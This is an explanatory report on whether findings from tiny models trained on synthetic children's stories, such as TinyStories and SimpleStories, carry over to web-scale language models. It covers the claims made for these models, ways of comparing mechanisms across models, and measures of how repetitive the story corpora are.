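# Whether findings from tiny models on narrow synthetic corpora transfer to web-scale models

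## What are story-trained models, and what was claimed for them?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. The best-known ones are web-trained models, which companies train on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Story-trained models learn only from artificial short stories and usually have fewer than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Researchers like them because one graphics processor can train one in about a day, and because a smaller model has fewer internal parts to examine. But researchers mostly use them to answer questions about the big models, and it is far from obvious that a finding from a story-trained model also holds for a web-trained one.

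Eldan and Li, two Microsoft researchers, started this line of work with *TinyStories* (2023). They reported that models with under 10 million parameters could write several paragraphs of consistent, nearly grammatical English if they were trained on stories that used only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Web-trained models of around 125 million parameters could rarely stay coherent beyond a few words.

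### The machinery

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words ("decor" and "ations", for example). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a story, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero it never does.

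During training, the model does the same prediction task on existing text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next tokens slightly more probable. Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* gives examples of what this simple task requires: some grammar to put "to" after "going", a fact to finish "the capital of France is", and a little logic to continue a passage that contains "not".

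Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The length of each list is the model's width, or hidden size, and the number of layers is its depth. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight the current token should put on each earlier token, then mixes in information from those tokens using these weights. A small network called the MLP then processes each position separately through units called neurons.

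The standard measure of success is cross-entropy loss, the model's average surprise at the true next token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(true next token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens predicted. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A true token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, one at 0.01 adds 4.6, and lower is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. The best loss that Eldan and Li recorded on held-out stories was 1.18, and e^1.18 is about 3.3, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens. Their narrowest twelve-layer model had a loss of 2.02, a perplexity of about 7.5. Such figures are comparable only between models that share a test text and a tokenizer.

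An n-gram is a run of N consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token using only counts of these runs, so it is a useful baseline for how well counting alone can predict text. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that represents a property of the text. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### How Eldan and Li made the stories

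Small models trained on web text write badly. English may be too complex for them, or web text may give them too much else to learn, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to store facts about everything as well as learn to form sentences. To distinguish between these explanations, Eldan and Li wanted a corpus that kept grammar, common facts and simple reasoning but lacked the breadth of web text. According to Quanta Magazine, Eldan thought of children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter.

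No one was going to pay authors for two million stories, so the two researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's large models of the time, write them. The trouble was sameness. Asked simply for stories suited to four-year-olds, GPT-4 set about a fifth of them in a park with children afraid of the slides, Eldan told Quanta Magazine. The remedy was to force variety through the prompt:

1. Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words, sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
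2. For each story, a program drew one word of each kind at random.
3. It also drew a random set of plot features, such as a dialogue, a twist, a bad ending or a moral.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then had to write a short story with those words and features, in language a three-year-old would likely follow.

One prompt in the paper asks for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 responded with a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes the roof down on it. If the three classes are about equal in size, 1,500 words allow some 125 million triples, so the words alone will seldom repeat as a set. The rest of the prompt hardly changes. (Microsoft's *Tiny but mighty*, a later company feature, puts the list at 3,000 words; the paper's figure is the better one to use.)

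The stories average about 175 words, according to *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025). Eldan and Li also made a second version, TinyStories-Instruct, which puts a random subset of four kinds of instructions before each story: words to include, a sentence to include, a list of features, and a summary.

### Grading by GPT-4

Ordinary benchmarks require a single right answer, so they can't test whether a model can tell a story. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which stop mid-sentence at a point that is grammatically awkward to complete. Each model wrote ten endings per opening at temperature 1. Eldan and Li then gave GPT-4 each opening with its ending and told it that a student had written the ending. GPT-4 first assessed the ending in words, then graded it out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency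 with the opening. The final scores are averages of these grades.

In the published example, the Lily story stops after "There was a loud". A 28-million-parameter model continued it with a thunderclap, a storm and a family sheltering under a tree. GPT-4 criticized the continuation for leaving out the shiny decorations, gave it 8 for grammar and 7 each for creativity and consistency, and estimated the student's age at 10 to 12.

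Here is a selection from the score table.

| Model | Training text | Loss on stories | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | stories | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| Width 128, 2 layers | stories | 1.92 | 6.43 | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | stories | 1.62 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 |
| Width 256, 2 layers | stories | 1.60 | 7.50 | 7.20 | 6.23 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | stories | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
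| GPT-2-small (125M) | web | – | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2-large (774M) | web | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | web | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The paper's best-known result is for a model with width 768 and 8 layers, which by the standard formula has very roughly 60 million parameters. It scored 8.62 for grammar and 9.34 for consistency, while GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, scored 6.43 and 6.04. GPT-4 gave its own endings only 8.75 for grammar, so the small model was close to the practical maximum. Even a two-layer model of width 128 tied with GPT-2-large on grammar.

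These numbers are now dated, and the headline comparison with GPT-2 was unfair because OpenAI trained that model, released in 2019, on a very different kind of text. Timothy Nguyen, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that a toddler trained only on toddler tasks might beat an adult at them. In the same article, Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI warned that GPT-4 may favour models it helped to train, and that Eldan and Li had not checked its grades against human ones. Bhagavatula did not expect this to undermine comparisons among the story-trained models, which seems right. But the grades are also somewhat noisy, so gaps of a few tenths are not reliable evidence. A twelve-layer model of width 768 had the same loss as the eight-layer one, 1.18, but scored 8.30 for grammar instead of 8.62.

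### What Eldan and Li claimed

Small models trained on stories can write simple stories. They drew interest mainly because they were also said to behave like large models in ways that make them worth studying.

Part of the evidence was a scaling law. A fixed amount of computation can train a big model briefly or a small one for longer, and earlier work on large models had found that the best size grows as a power of that amount. Eldan and Li trained models with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, picked the best for each amount of computation, and saw what looked like a power law again. They suggested that the phenomenon might be universal, but conceded that they had rather few points. They also found that grammar levelled off early, consistency came later and at larger sizes, and creativity was still well short of GPT-4's in their biggest models. They reported some reasoning too.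 In one prompt, Lily asks for a dog and her mother refuses, "so instead she asked". A four-layer model, which the paper labels 33M, finished with "her dad for a cat". The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li* pointed out that "dog" is both the nearer and the more frequent noun, which makes the sentence a decent test. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, still leaned towards "dog".

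Second, Eldan and Li proposed that a model's width matters more for knowing facts and its depth more for keeping track of context. Their one-layer model completed some factual prompts correctly (a tired Alice went "to bed with a big smile on her face") but failed every prompt that depended on remembering who was who. An eight-layer model of width 64 got no facts right but kept track of the context several times. Following instructions also depended on depth. At width 768, adding a second layer raised the instruction-following score from 5.81 to 7.97.

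The table supports only a weaker version of this claim. A model of width 256 with two layers has the same consistency score, 7.20, as one of width 128 with twelve. So width improves consistency too, and here doubling it made up for having ten fewer layers. Depth seems to change the balance between consistency and grammar, because at equal consistency the shallow, wide model has better grammar (7.50 against 7.25). The same pattern appears between width 128 with two layers and width 64 with twelve. Either grammar gap is small enough to be noise, but both favor the wider, shallower model. Eldan and Li called the findings on width and depth "only suggestive".

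Eldan and Li's third claim, that small models are easier to interpret, has probably had the most lasting influence. They plotted the attention of each of the 16 heads in a single-layer model as it wrote about Lucy, Tom and a lost banana. Several heads attended to tokens at a fixed distance back, which differed from head to head. Others attended according to meaning. In one, the words "the" and "a" attended to "banana", and in another most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy". They also ran 20 stories through a model with 1 million parameters and listed the tokens that most activated a given neuron. One neuron responded to pronouns acting as the subject of a sentence, another to the action, and a third to adjectives. The neuron with the strongest response fired where a story introduces its main character. When they did the same with two neurons of GPT-2 XL, they could not see a role for either.

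That last contrast is weak evidence, because two neurons are a tiny sample and GPT-2 XL differs from the small model in its training text as well as its size. Its neurons were also tested only on children's stories. If one of them responded to legal prose or computer code, the 20 stories would not have revealed it. Eldan and Li described the whole section as preliminary and meant to encourage further work, which it did.

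### Who took it up

TinyStories appealed to researchers mostly for practical reasons. Each model between 1 and 35 million parameters took at most 30 hours to train on a single V100, a data-centre processor that was already old in 2023, and Eldan and Li put the stories and the trained models online. By August 2026 Hugging Face, the main public library of models and datasets, listed 90 models and 67 datasets that cite *TinyStories* (2023). Finke and colleagues credit the corpus with a large part in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. Others valued its regularity. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of the geometry of language models' internal representations, uses it partly because the vocabulary is small relative to the amount of text, so each token has plenty of examples. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in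 Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) replaces the transcribed speech in a 100-million-word training corpus with 39.7 million words of TinyStories.

TinyStories soon had successors, the main one being SimpleStories, by Finke and colleagues, with about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. Its prompts specify a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, and often the first letter of the story. Each story keeps these labels so that researchers can test whether a model has learned them. Finke and colleagues trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the dataset. They also pointed out that the older model called TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters if the count includes the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Comparing model sizes across papers therefore requires checking which count each paper uses.

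delphi-suite's *cleaned version of TinyStories v2 dataset* comes with models that go down to about 50,000 parameters. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) moved the recipe to Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, where models of 54 million parameters again did better on fluency (8.1 to 8.6) than on context (7.2 to 7.7). *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 languages of India and is meant for models of 10 to 200 million parameters.

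### The distance to web-trained models

Web-scale models have meanwhile grown. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). It has more than 15,000 times as many parameters as the best-scoring story-trained model in the table, a difference this report calls the size gap.

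The data gap, the difference in breadth of training text, is harder to put in one number. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super, a model of 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text in 20 natural and 43 programming languages, according to the article *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Two million stories of 175 words come to about 350 million words, in one language and one genre. Training compute also differs: Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 processors for just over 30 days, or about 1.5 million processor-hours, while a story-trained model took 30 hours on one much slower chip.

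### The case against

All of these claims assume that a model which writes a good story has learned something about English, and that its internals are therefore worth comparing with those of a model that clearly has. A sceptic can reject this assumption. The pipeline prompts the same two models a couple of million times for the same kind of story with a few words changed, and Finke and colleagues found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the results. A small network can produce a passable story if it has learned the stock openings and names, a few plot shapes and the patterns of a tiny vocabulary. GPT-4, which wrote part of the corpus, also grades the stories. On this view, high marks are to be expected and are weak evidence that the network has learned English.

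*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) rebuilt the TinyStories pipeline with an open model, then changed the prompts to ask for stories aimed at college-educated adults, with words like "verisimilitude" in place of "dog". Models of 33 million parameters learned to continue these stories about as coherently as Llama-3.1-70B, a web-trained model some two thousand times larger. The task was therefore easy even without childlike language. In slides on the same work, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick point to the template, which leaves "fewer unique patterns to learn". When the small models continued openings from a different corpus, even another synthetic one, their coherence dropped sharply, except between TinyStories and its near-copy.

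Eldan and Li had evidence that their models do not copy training stories, but admitted they could not rule out what they called complex template matching, where a model keeps the outline of a plot and changes the details. If these models do this, a neuron that activates when the hero is introduced may be part of the template and not show how a web-trained model handles characters. A larger model trained on the same stories would not solve this problem, since it would have the same templates to learn.

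## What would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A finding transfers if it holds, in a stated respect, in another model with a different size or different training data. Template matching in a story-trained model would undermine some findings about it, such as a neuron for the hero, but not others. A measuring technique that researchers debugged on the same model might work on any model. The respect that matters depends on the kind of finding, and there are at least six kinds.

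### What can transfer

Findings about research methods probably transfer most reliably. To learn how much a part of a model matters, researchers can replace its output with its average and measure how much the loss increases. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates that increase from the slope of the loss. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested attribution patching on five training runs of a 104,000-parameter transformer trained to track nested brackets. In three of the runs, its estimates correlated negatively with the measured increases. A slower method called integrated gradients, which adds up the slope all the way from the average output to the actual one, reached correlations above 0.9995. McCann then repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M, a web-trained model with 70 million parameters, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.05 and integrated gradients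 0.98. A theorem guarantees that integrated gradients is accurate in any model, whatever its training data, apart from small numerical errors.

Mechanisms such as circuits are riskier, because researchers usually study them in only one model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or even whether retraining GPT-2 Small would produce it again.

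A qualitative regularity of training describes the order in which things happen. Early in training, for example, a model's predictions mostly reflect how common each token is. Later they resemble those of a bigram model, which looks at one previous token, and then those of longer n-gram models. Sean Trott describes this sequence in models of about 124 million parameters in *How a model got its weights*, and reports that it holds across sizes and corpora. Nguyen (2024) saw a similar progression on TinyStories in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Such a finding can transfer to another model even if every stage comes earlier or later.

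Numerical constants are much less likely to transfer. The exponent of a scaling law, or the number of tokens after which an ability appears, may change with the tokenizer, the corpus or the amount of text per training step. A ranking of design choices transfers more easily, because design A only has to beat design B in both settings, by any margin. The ranking can still flip if B improves faster than A as models get larger.

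A small model's success at a task supports a firmer conclusion than its failure. One small model that writes coherent stories refutes the claim that coherence always takes a billion parameters. When a small model fails, the cause could be its size or its limited training text. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which uses TinyStories, warns that the corpus limits how complex the learned behaviour can be, and does not anticipate "highly intricate neural circuits". Failing to find such a circuit in a story-trained model is therefore very weak evidence that web-trained models lack one.

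### The size gap and the data gap

A large web-trained model differs from a tiny story-trained one in two ways at once. Crossing the two differences gives four combinations:

| | Narrow data (stories) | Web data |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | a 28M story-trained model | Pythia-14M, Pythia-70M |
| Large | a 1.4B model trained on TinyStories | GPT2-XL (1.5B) |

Two models in the same row differ in data, so comparing them isolates the data gap. Two models in the same column isolate the size gap. A comparison from the top left to the bottom right mixes the gaps. If q is any property that researchers can measure in all four models, then

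q(large, web) − q(tiny, stories) = [q(large, web) − q(tiny, web)] + [q(tiny, web) − q(tiny, stories)]

The first bracket is the effect of size on web data, and the second is the effect of data at tiny size. Comparing only the tiny story-trained model with the large web-trained model gives the sum of these effects, but not either one separately. Going through the large story-trained model instead gives the same sum, but divides it the same way only if size has the same effect on both kinds of text. That seems unlikely. Adding four layers to Eldan and Li's best model did not lower its loss on stories, while web text is varied enough for extra parameters to keep helping up to much larger sizes.

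Eldan and Li open their paper with this kind of diagonal comparison. In the prompt, Tom serves Jane some soup and she makes a face. In GPT2-XL's continuation, the soup is "too old", and Tom scowls that it has to be "fresh like your daughter". In the continuation from a story-trained model with 28 million parameters, the soup is bitter, and Tom apologizes and finds her some bread and cheese. The comparison isn't controlled, although Eldan and Li describe the two models' architectures and training schemes as "essentially the same". GPT2-XL has about 54 times as many parameters and learned from web text, while the small model's vocabulary is limited to the 10,000 most common tokens. The prompt is also a children's story, so it is in-distribution (similar to the training text) for the small model in a way that it isn't for GPT2-XL.

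If extra parameters don't make a model worse at stories, the narrow data must account for the small model's entire advantage and also make up for any disadvantage from its size. But the comparison can't explain a difference in the models' internals, such as the contrast between their neurons.

The same problem affects a more careful study. Nguyen measured how often a transformer's top choice for the next token matches that of a simple counting rule, using the best-fitting rule for each prediction. They matched 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. But the TinyStories model had 160 million parameters and made four passes over its data, while the Wikipedia model had 1.4 billion and made one pass. Some of the 11-point difference may therefore come from size or training time, so it doesn't by itself show that Wikipedia requires a model to go further beyond counting.

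Agreement between a tiny story-trained model and a large web-trained one is more informative than disagreement. If both models use the same mechanism, it has transferred, and no other models are needed to establish that. Matching numbers are weaker evidence, because an increase from size and a decrease from data can cancel. If the finding doesn't transfer, testing a tiny web-trained model and a large story-trained one can help explain why.

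The hardest combination to study is a large model trained on a narrow corpus. TinyStories has only 480 million tokens, so a large model soon starts to memorize it. When Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on it to study overfitting, the model began to overfit after around four passes. Web-scale corpora differ from TinyStories in amount as well as breadth: the Pythia models each saw about 300 billion tokens. A clean test of breadth would compare TinyStories with a random 480 million tokens of web text.

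### When do two models have the same mechanism?

For mechanisms, it is also hard to say what counts as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the individual model instance, which consists of an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a training dataset. Architecture includes the number of parameters, so moving from a tiny model on a narrow corpus to a web-scale model changes both the architecture and the dataset. The initial parameters are random and depend on a number called the seed. Training the same architecture on the same data with a new seed gives a useful baseline, because a finding that doesn't hold across seeds is unlikely to hold across changes in model size or training data.

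In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads in Pythia-14M that attach adjectives to their nouns, and who reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Read literally, this claim can't transfer to another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and head 2 need not do the same job after retraining. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are alike, so they compare cells by properties such as function, connections and timing. Trott proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for language models.

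| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | Removing the adjective heads causes the same mistakes in both models |
| Developmental | The components appear at a similar point in training | Both models form the heads after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The components sit in the same layer, or equally far up the stack | The heads are halfway up in a 6-layer and a 24-layer model |
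| Relational | The components connect to others in the same way | An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, relies on a head that looks one token back |
| Configurational | The components occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | The same direction in both models stands for "noun" |

Trott considers only agreement on the functional axis strictly necessary. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and disagreement can also be informative, especially if it follows from a known difference between the models. But functional agreement has to be tested carefully. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that help a model distinguish the senses of "lamb" by attending to a cue such as "marinated". According to Trott, the heads in smaller models often stopped working when the cue moved or changed its part of speech, which suggests that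 some of them just attended to the previous token. Heads in larger models were more robust, but the original sentences alone would not have revealed this difference.

Naive comparisons are most misleading on the configurational axis. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second seed's activations worse than a constant guess. McCann then fitted a single rotation of the coordinates on one batch of activations, and with it the share of variance explained came within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieves on its own seed. The bracket model behaved the same way. So the seeds appear to have very similar features in different coordinates, and a researcher who skipped the rotation would have concluded that nothing transferred. This is also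 one of the few results checked in both a tiny, narrow model and a web-trained one, although 70 million parameters is still small and McCann leaves open whether the result holds above 10 billion.

### An experiment on previous-token heads

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on about the simplest mechanism a transformer can have, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. The test models were Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine seeds each. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through every model at 16 points in its training and gave each head a score:

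R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention from token i that goes to the previous token. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, the model's highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes (R² = 0.95). Scores over time correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. A high R² is somewhat easy to get here, because all the models start low and end high, and most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps. It would still have been much lower if scores had begun to climb at very different times in different sizes.

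Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other agreement.

Larger models also systematically started earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. Two models of different sizes had more similar histories if both were large, and the seeds of Pythia-14M formed a cluster well away from the rest. This is a bit of a problem for research on story-trained models, because most of them are about that small or smaller, and the smallest models may be the least typical.

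Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not remove them to see what they contribute to predictions, so the functional axis remains untested. The models differ in size and seed, but all of them learned from the same text, at about 2 million tokens per step. The onset could therefore be a property of transformers in general, of that corpus or of the training schedule, and the experiment can't show whether it depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens. If the onset always came at 2 billion tokens, a model trained on TinyStories would have to read the whole corpus more than four times before it formed such heads, which doesn't seem very likely and would be easy to check. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings generalize at all, they should do so for a simple mechanism in closely related models. Trott's proposed next steps include testing models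 trained on other languages.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long worried about whether their stand-ins are good ones. They study rats because they can't do the same experiments on people. To show that a rat is a good stand-in, they need to know that the relevant causes work the same way in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rat. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In Khosrowi's schematic version (*Extrapolation of causal effects*, 2019), X causes Z and Z causes Y in the animal. Someone who confirms both links in humans has already shown that X causes Y in humans, so they no longer need the animal.

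One approach is to assume that findings transfer unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. For example, someone might argue that what holds in a tiny model should hold in a web-scale model because both are transformers. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this rule is most permissive when researchers know least about the two systems, because that is when they are aware of the fewest differences.

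Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the model system, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the disease too. Experiments on humans would have been unethical, so toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Laboratory work on human cells also supported the conclusion that rats were the better model for humans.

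Ideally, researchers compare the two species at a late bottleneck, a stage close to the outcome that every effect has to pass through. If the bottleneck responds to the poison in both species, any differences earlier in the chain didn't stop the effect, so researchers don't need to examine those stages. Steel therefore avoids the circle with only partial knowledge of the target.

### Process tracing in language models

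Suppose that a story-trained model correctly continues a passage with "Lily" instead of "Tom", and that researchers want to know whether web-trained models do it in the same way. They could proceed as follows:

1. Remove components of the story-trained model one at a time to find the heads that carry the name forward.
2. List the stages where either gap could plausibly matter. Stories follow stock patterns, so the heads may rely on a cue such as "the first name in the text", which would be much less reliable on the web. Larger models often have several heads that do similar work, so removing one may have little effect.
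3. Test those stages in a tiny web-trained model, which crosses only the data gap.
4. Repeat the test in larger web-trained models, which crosses the size gap.

If the mechanism disappears at step 3, the data gap caused it. But bottlenecks are harder to find in transformers than in toxicology. Each layer adds its result to a token's list of numbers without erasing what was there, so information can usually bypass any single head.

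In other ways AI researchers have it easier than toxicologists. They can open up a large model and remove parts of it if its developer has released the weights. Trott considers the objection that automated tools might soon find the circuits in every new model directly, which would make stand-ins unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to interpret the results. Researchers can trace much less in closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models are generally ill-suited to scientific inference because outsiders know too little about how companies build and run them.

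Even successful process tracing supports only a modest conclusion. Steel's formal result establishes that a cause has a positive effect in some members of the target population, but not how large the effect is. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that it doesn't establish the mechanism either, since different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of outcomes. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common the relevant conditions are, how strong each effect is, and which causal links exist. Differences at any level can change a numerical constant, but differences at the first two don't change whether a causal link exists, unless an effect shrinks to zero.

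Khosrowi also argues that process tracing works best when the effect has already occurred in the target. People exposed to aflatoxin already had liver cancer, and the question was what had caused it. Explaining a behaviour that web-trained models already show is a similar problem. Predicting which design will work best in a model nobody has trained yet is harder, because there is no process in the target to examine.

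Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, suggests that extrapolation may sometimes work without process tracing, and scaling laws look like an example. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers can predict a large model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget. To do this, researchers fit a curve to earlier training runs, without knowing what goes on inside the model. But that success comes from a record of predictions that researchers have checked against larger models, and most findings from story-trained models have no such record.

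## How much more predictable is story text than web text?

The sceptic's argument depends on TinyStories being so repetitive that a small network can write a passable story from stock parts. Nobody disputes that TinyStories is more predictable than web text, since Eldan and Li deliberately made it "less diverse" than natural text, but the size of the difference is less obvious. The best available estimate of it is about one nat per token. At each step of a story, a well-trained model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among three or four equally likely tokens, compared with ten to fourteen in a Wikipedia article.

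### Four measures of repetition

The simplest measure is the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of n words, in a fixed amount of text. For example, "once upon a time there was a dog" and "once upon a time there was a cat" each contain five runs of four words. Four of the runs occur in both sentences, so only six of the ten are distinct. Two sentences of the same length from unrelated news articles would almost certainly have ten distinct runs. The two corpora have to be the same size, because a larger share of the runs in a longer corpus repeat earlier ones.

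The compression ratio is a file's original size divided by its size after compression with gzip, a standard program that replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy. A higher ratio means more repetition, though some papers, such as *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), use the inverse.

Two sentences can also share a grammatical pattern without sharing many words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the template rate to measure this. Software labels every word with its part of speech and finds the most frequent runs of labels in the corpus, typically the top hundred runs of six. These runs are called templates, and the template rate is the percentage of texts that contain at least one. "A little girl named Lily." and "a big dog named Max." count as the same template. Longer texts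 have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also calculate the number of templates per word.

Next-token entropy is the most fundamental of the four. It is the average surprise of a perfect predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, define it separately for each length of context:

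H(n) = −average of ln P(next token | the n tokens before it)

H(n) falls as n grows, because more context can only help a perfect predictor. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers use the loss of a trained model. That loss is an upper bound on the entropy, because a model with wrong probabilities has a higher average loss than a perfect predictor. A low loss therefore proves that a text is predictable, but a high loss may only be due to a poor model.

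### Stock phrases and stock sentences

Finke and colleagues counted how many stories contain each four-word phrase in a random tenth of TinyStories and of their own dataset, SimpleStories. These are the five most common phrases in each sample, excluding any that largely overlap with a more common one.

| TinyStories | Share of stories | SimpleStories | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| once upon a time | 59.4% | took a deep breath | 7.5% |
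| there was a little | 28.2% | the sun began to | 5.0% |
| a little girl named | 16.5% | from that day on | 4.3% |
| a time there was | 11.6% | felt a spark of | 3.7% |
| from that day on | 9.7% | felt a rush of | 3.5% |

The 59% matches a separate count. In Nguyen's copy of the corpus, 1,426,581 of 2,118,438 stories begin with "Once" and 1,258,475 (59%) with "Once upon". A model based only on these counts would give "Once" a probability of 0.67 at the start of a story, a surprisal of 0.40 nats, and then give "upon" a probability of 0.88, a surprisal of 0.13 nats. The "a" that follows has a surprisal of less than 0.001 nats.

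The phrase "once upon a time" explains very little of the gap. Nguyen's stories average about 227 tokens, and a small model's loss on an average Wikipedia token is 2.6 nats. If a model predicted all four tokens of the phrase with zero loss, its total loss would fall by about 10.5 nats in 59% of the stories, which is less than 0.03 nats per token over the whole corpus. The total difference between the two kinds of text is about forty times larger, so the rest of each story must also be easier to predict.

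Much of the phrase-level repetition comes from the prompts and has little to do with writing for children. When Finke and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini which part of speech and letter to start most stories with, the most common phrase's share fell from 59% to 7.5%. The stories stayed easy to read, with an average reading level of third grade in American schools, half a grade above TinyStories.

Sentence patterns differ less. The template rate is 100 for TinyStories and 88.9 for SimpleStories, but the 100 looks suspicious. It comes from a single template, a sentence ending in an adjective, a noun, "named" and a name (as in "a little girl named Lily."), which supposedly occurs in every story. The next most frequent template occurs in 34% of them. The 100 is hard to believe because "a little girl named" appears in 17% of stories and "a little boy named" in 6%.

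Templates per word are a safer basis for comparison. TinyStories has 0.026, or one template every 38 words, and SimpleStories has 0.016, or one every 62. Human writing covers a similar range. In Shaib and colleagues' samples, news articles had 0.020 templates per word, short human summaries of those articles had 0.013, and human summaries of film reviews had 0.040. The articles had a template rate of 98.4% and their summaries only 36.0%, mostly because the articles are longer. These comparisons are rough, since the samples differ in size and each has its own hundred templates. Still, by this measure TinyStories is no more formulaic than some professional writing.

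### Distinct n-grams

The gap is much wider in counts of actual tokens. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted distinct n-grams in 100-million-token samples. TinyStories and their own synthetic corpora all had far fewer than any of three corpora used to train models on web text: FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational value), Dolma and SlimPajama. Their appendix gives counts for whole training sets of about a billion tokens each, including the synthetic stories for college-educated adults.

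| Length of run | TinyStories | Synthetic adult stories | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-Edu ÷ TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 52,100 | 109,000 | 3.4 |
| 2 tokens | 2.9 million | 7.9 million | 42.6 million | 14.7 |
| 4 tokens | 87.5 million | 161 million | 574 million | 6.6 |
| 8 tokens | 502 million | 688 million | 943 million | 1.9 |

How many times more varied web text is therefore depends on the length of the runs counted. Almost every long run is new in any corpus, so the counts of distinct runs approach the total number of tokens and the ratio falls towards one. Runs of four tokens are perhaps the most useful to compare. The average one occurs more than ten times in TinyStories and fewer than two times in FineWeb-Edu, so a model trained on stories gets far more examples of each.

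Still, more than half of the eight-token runs in TinyStories are distinct, so the corpus isn't just a few stories with the names changed. The TinyStories count may be a little low, because Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's copy has 4.9 million documents, more than twice as many as Nguyen's, and Finke and colleagues report that the corpus contains duplicates.

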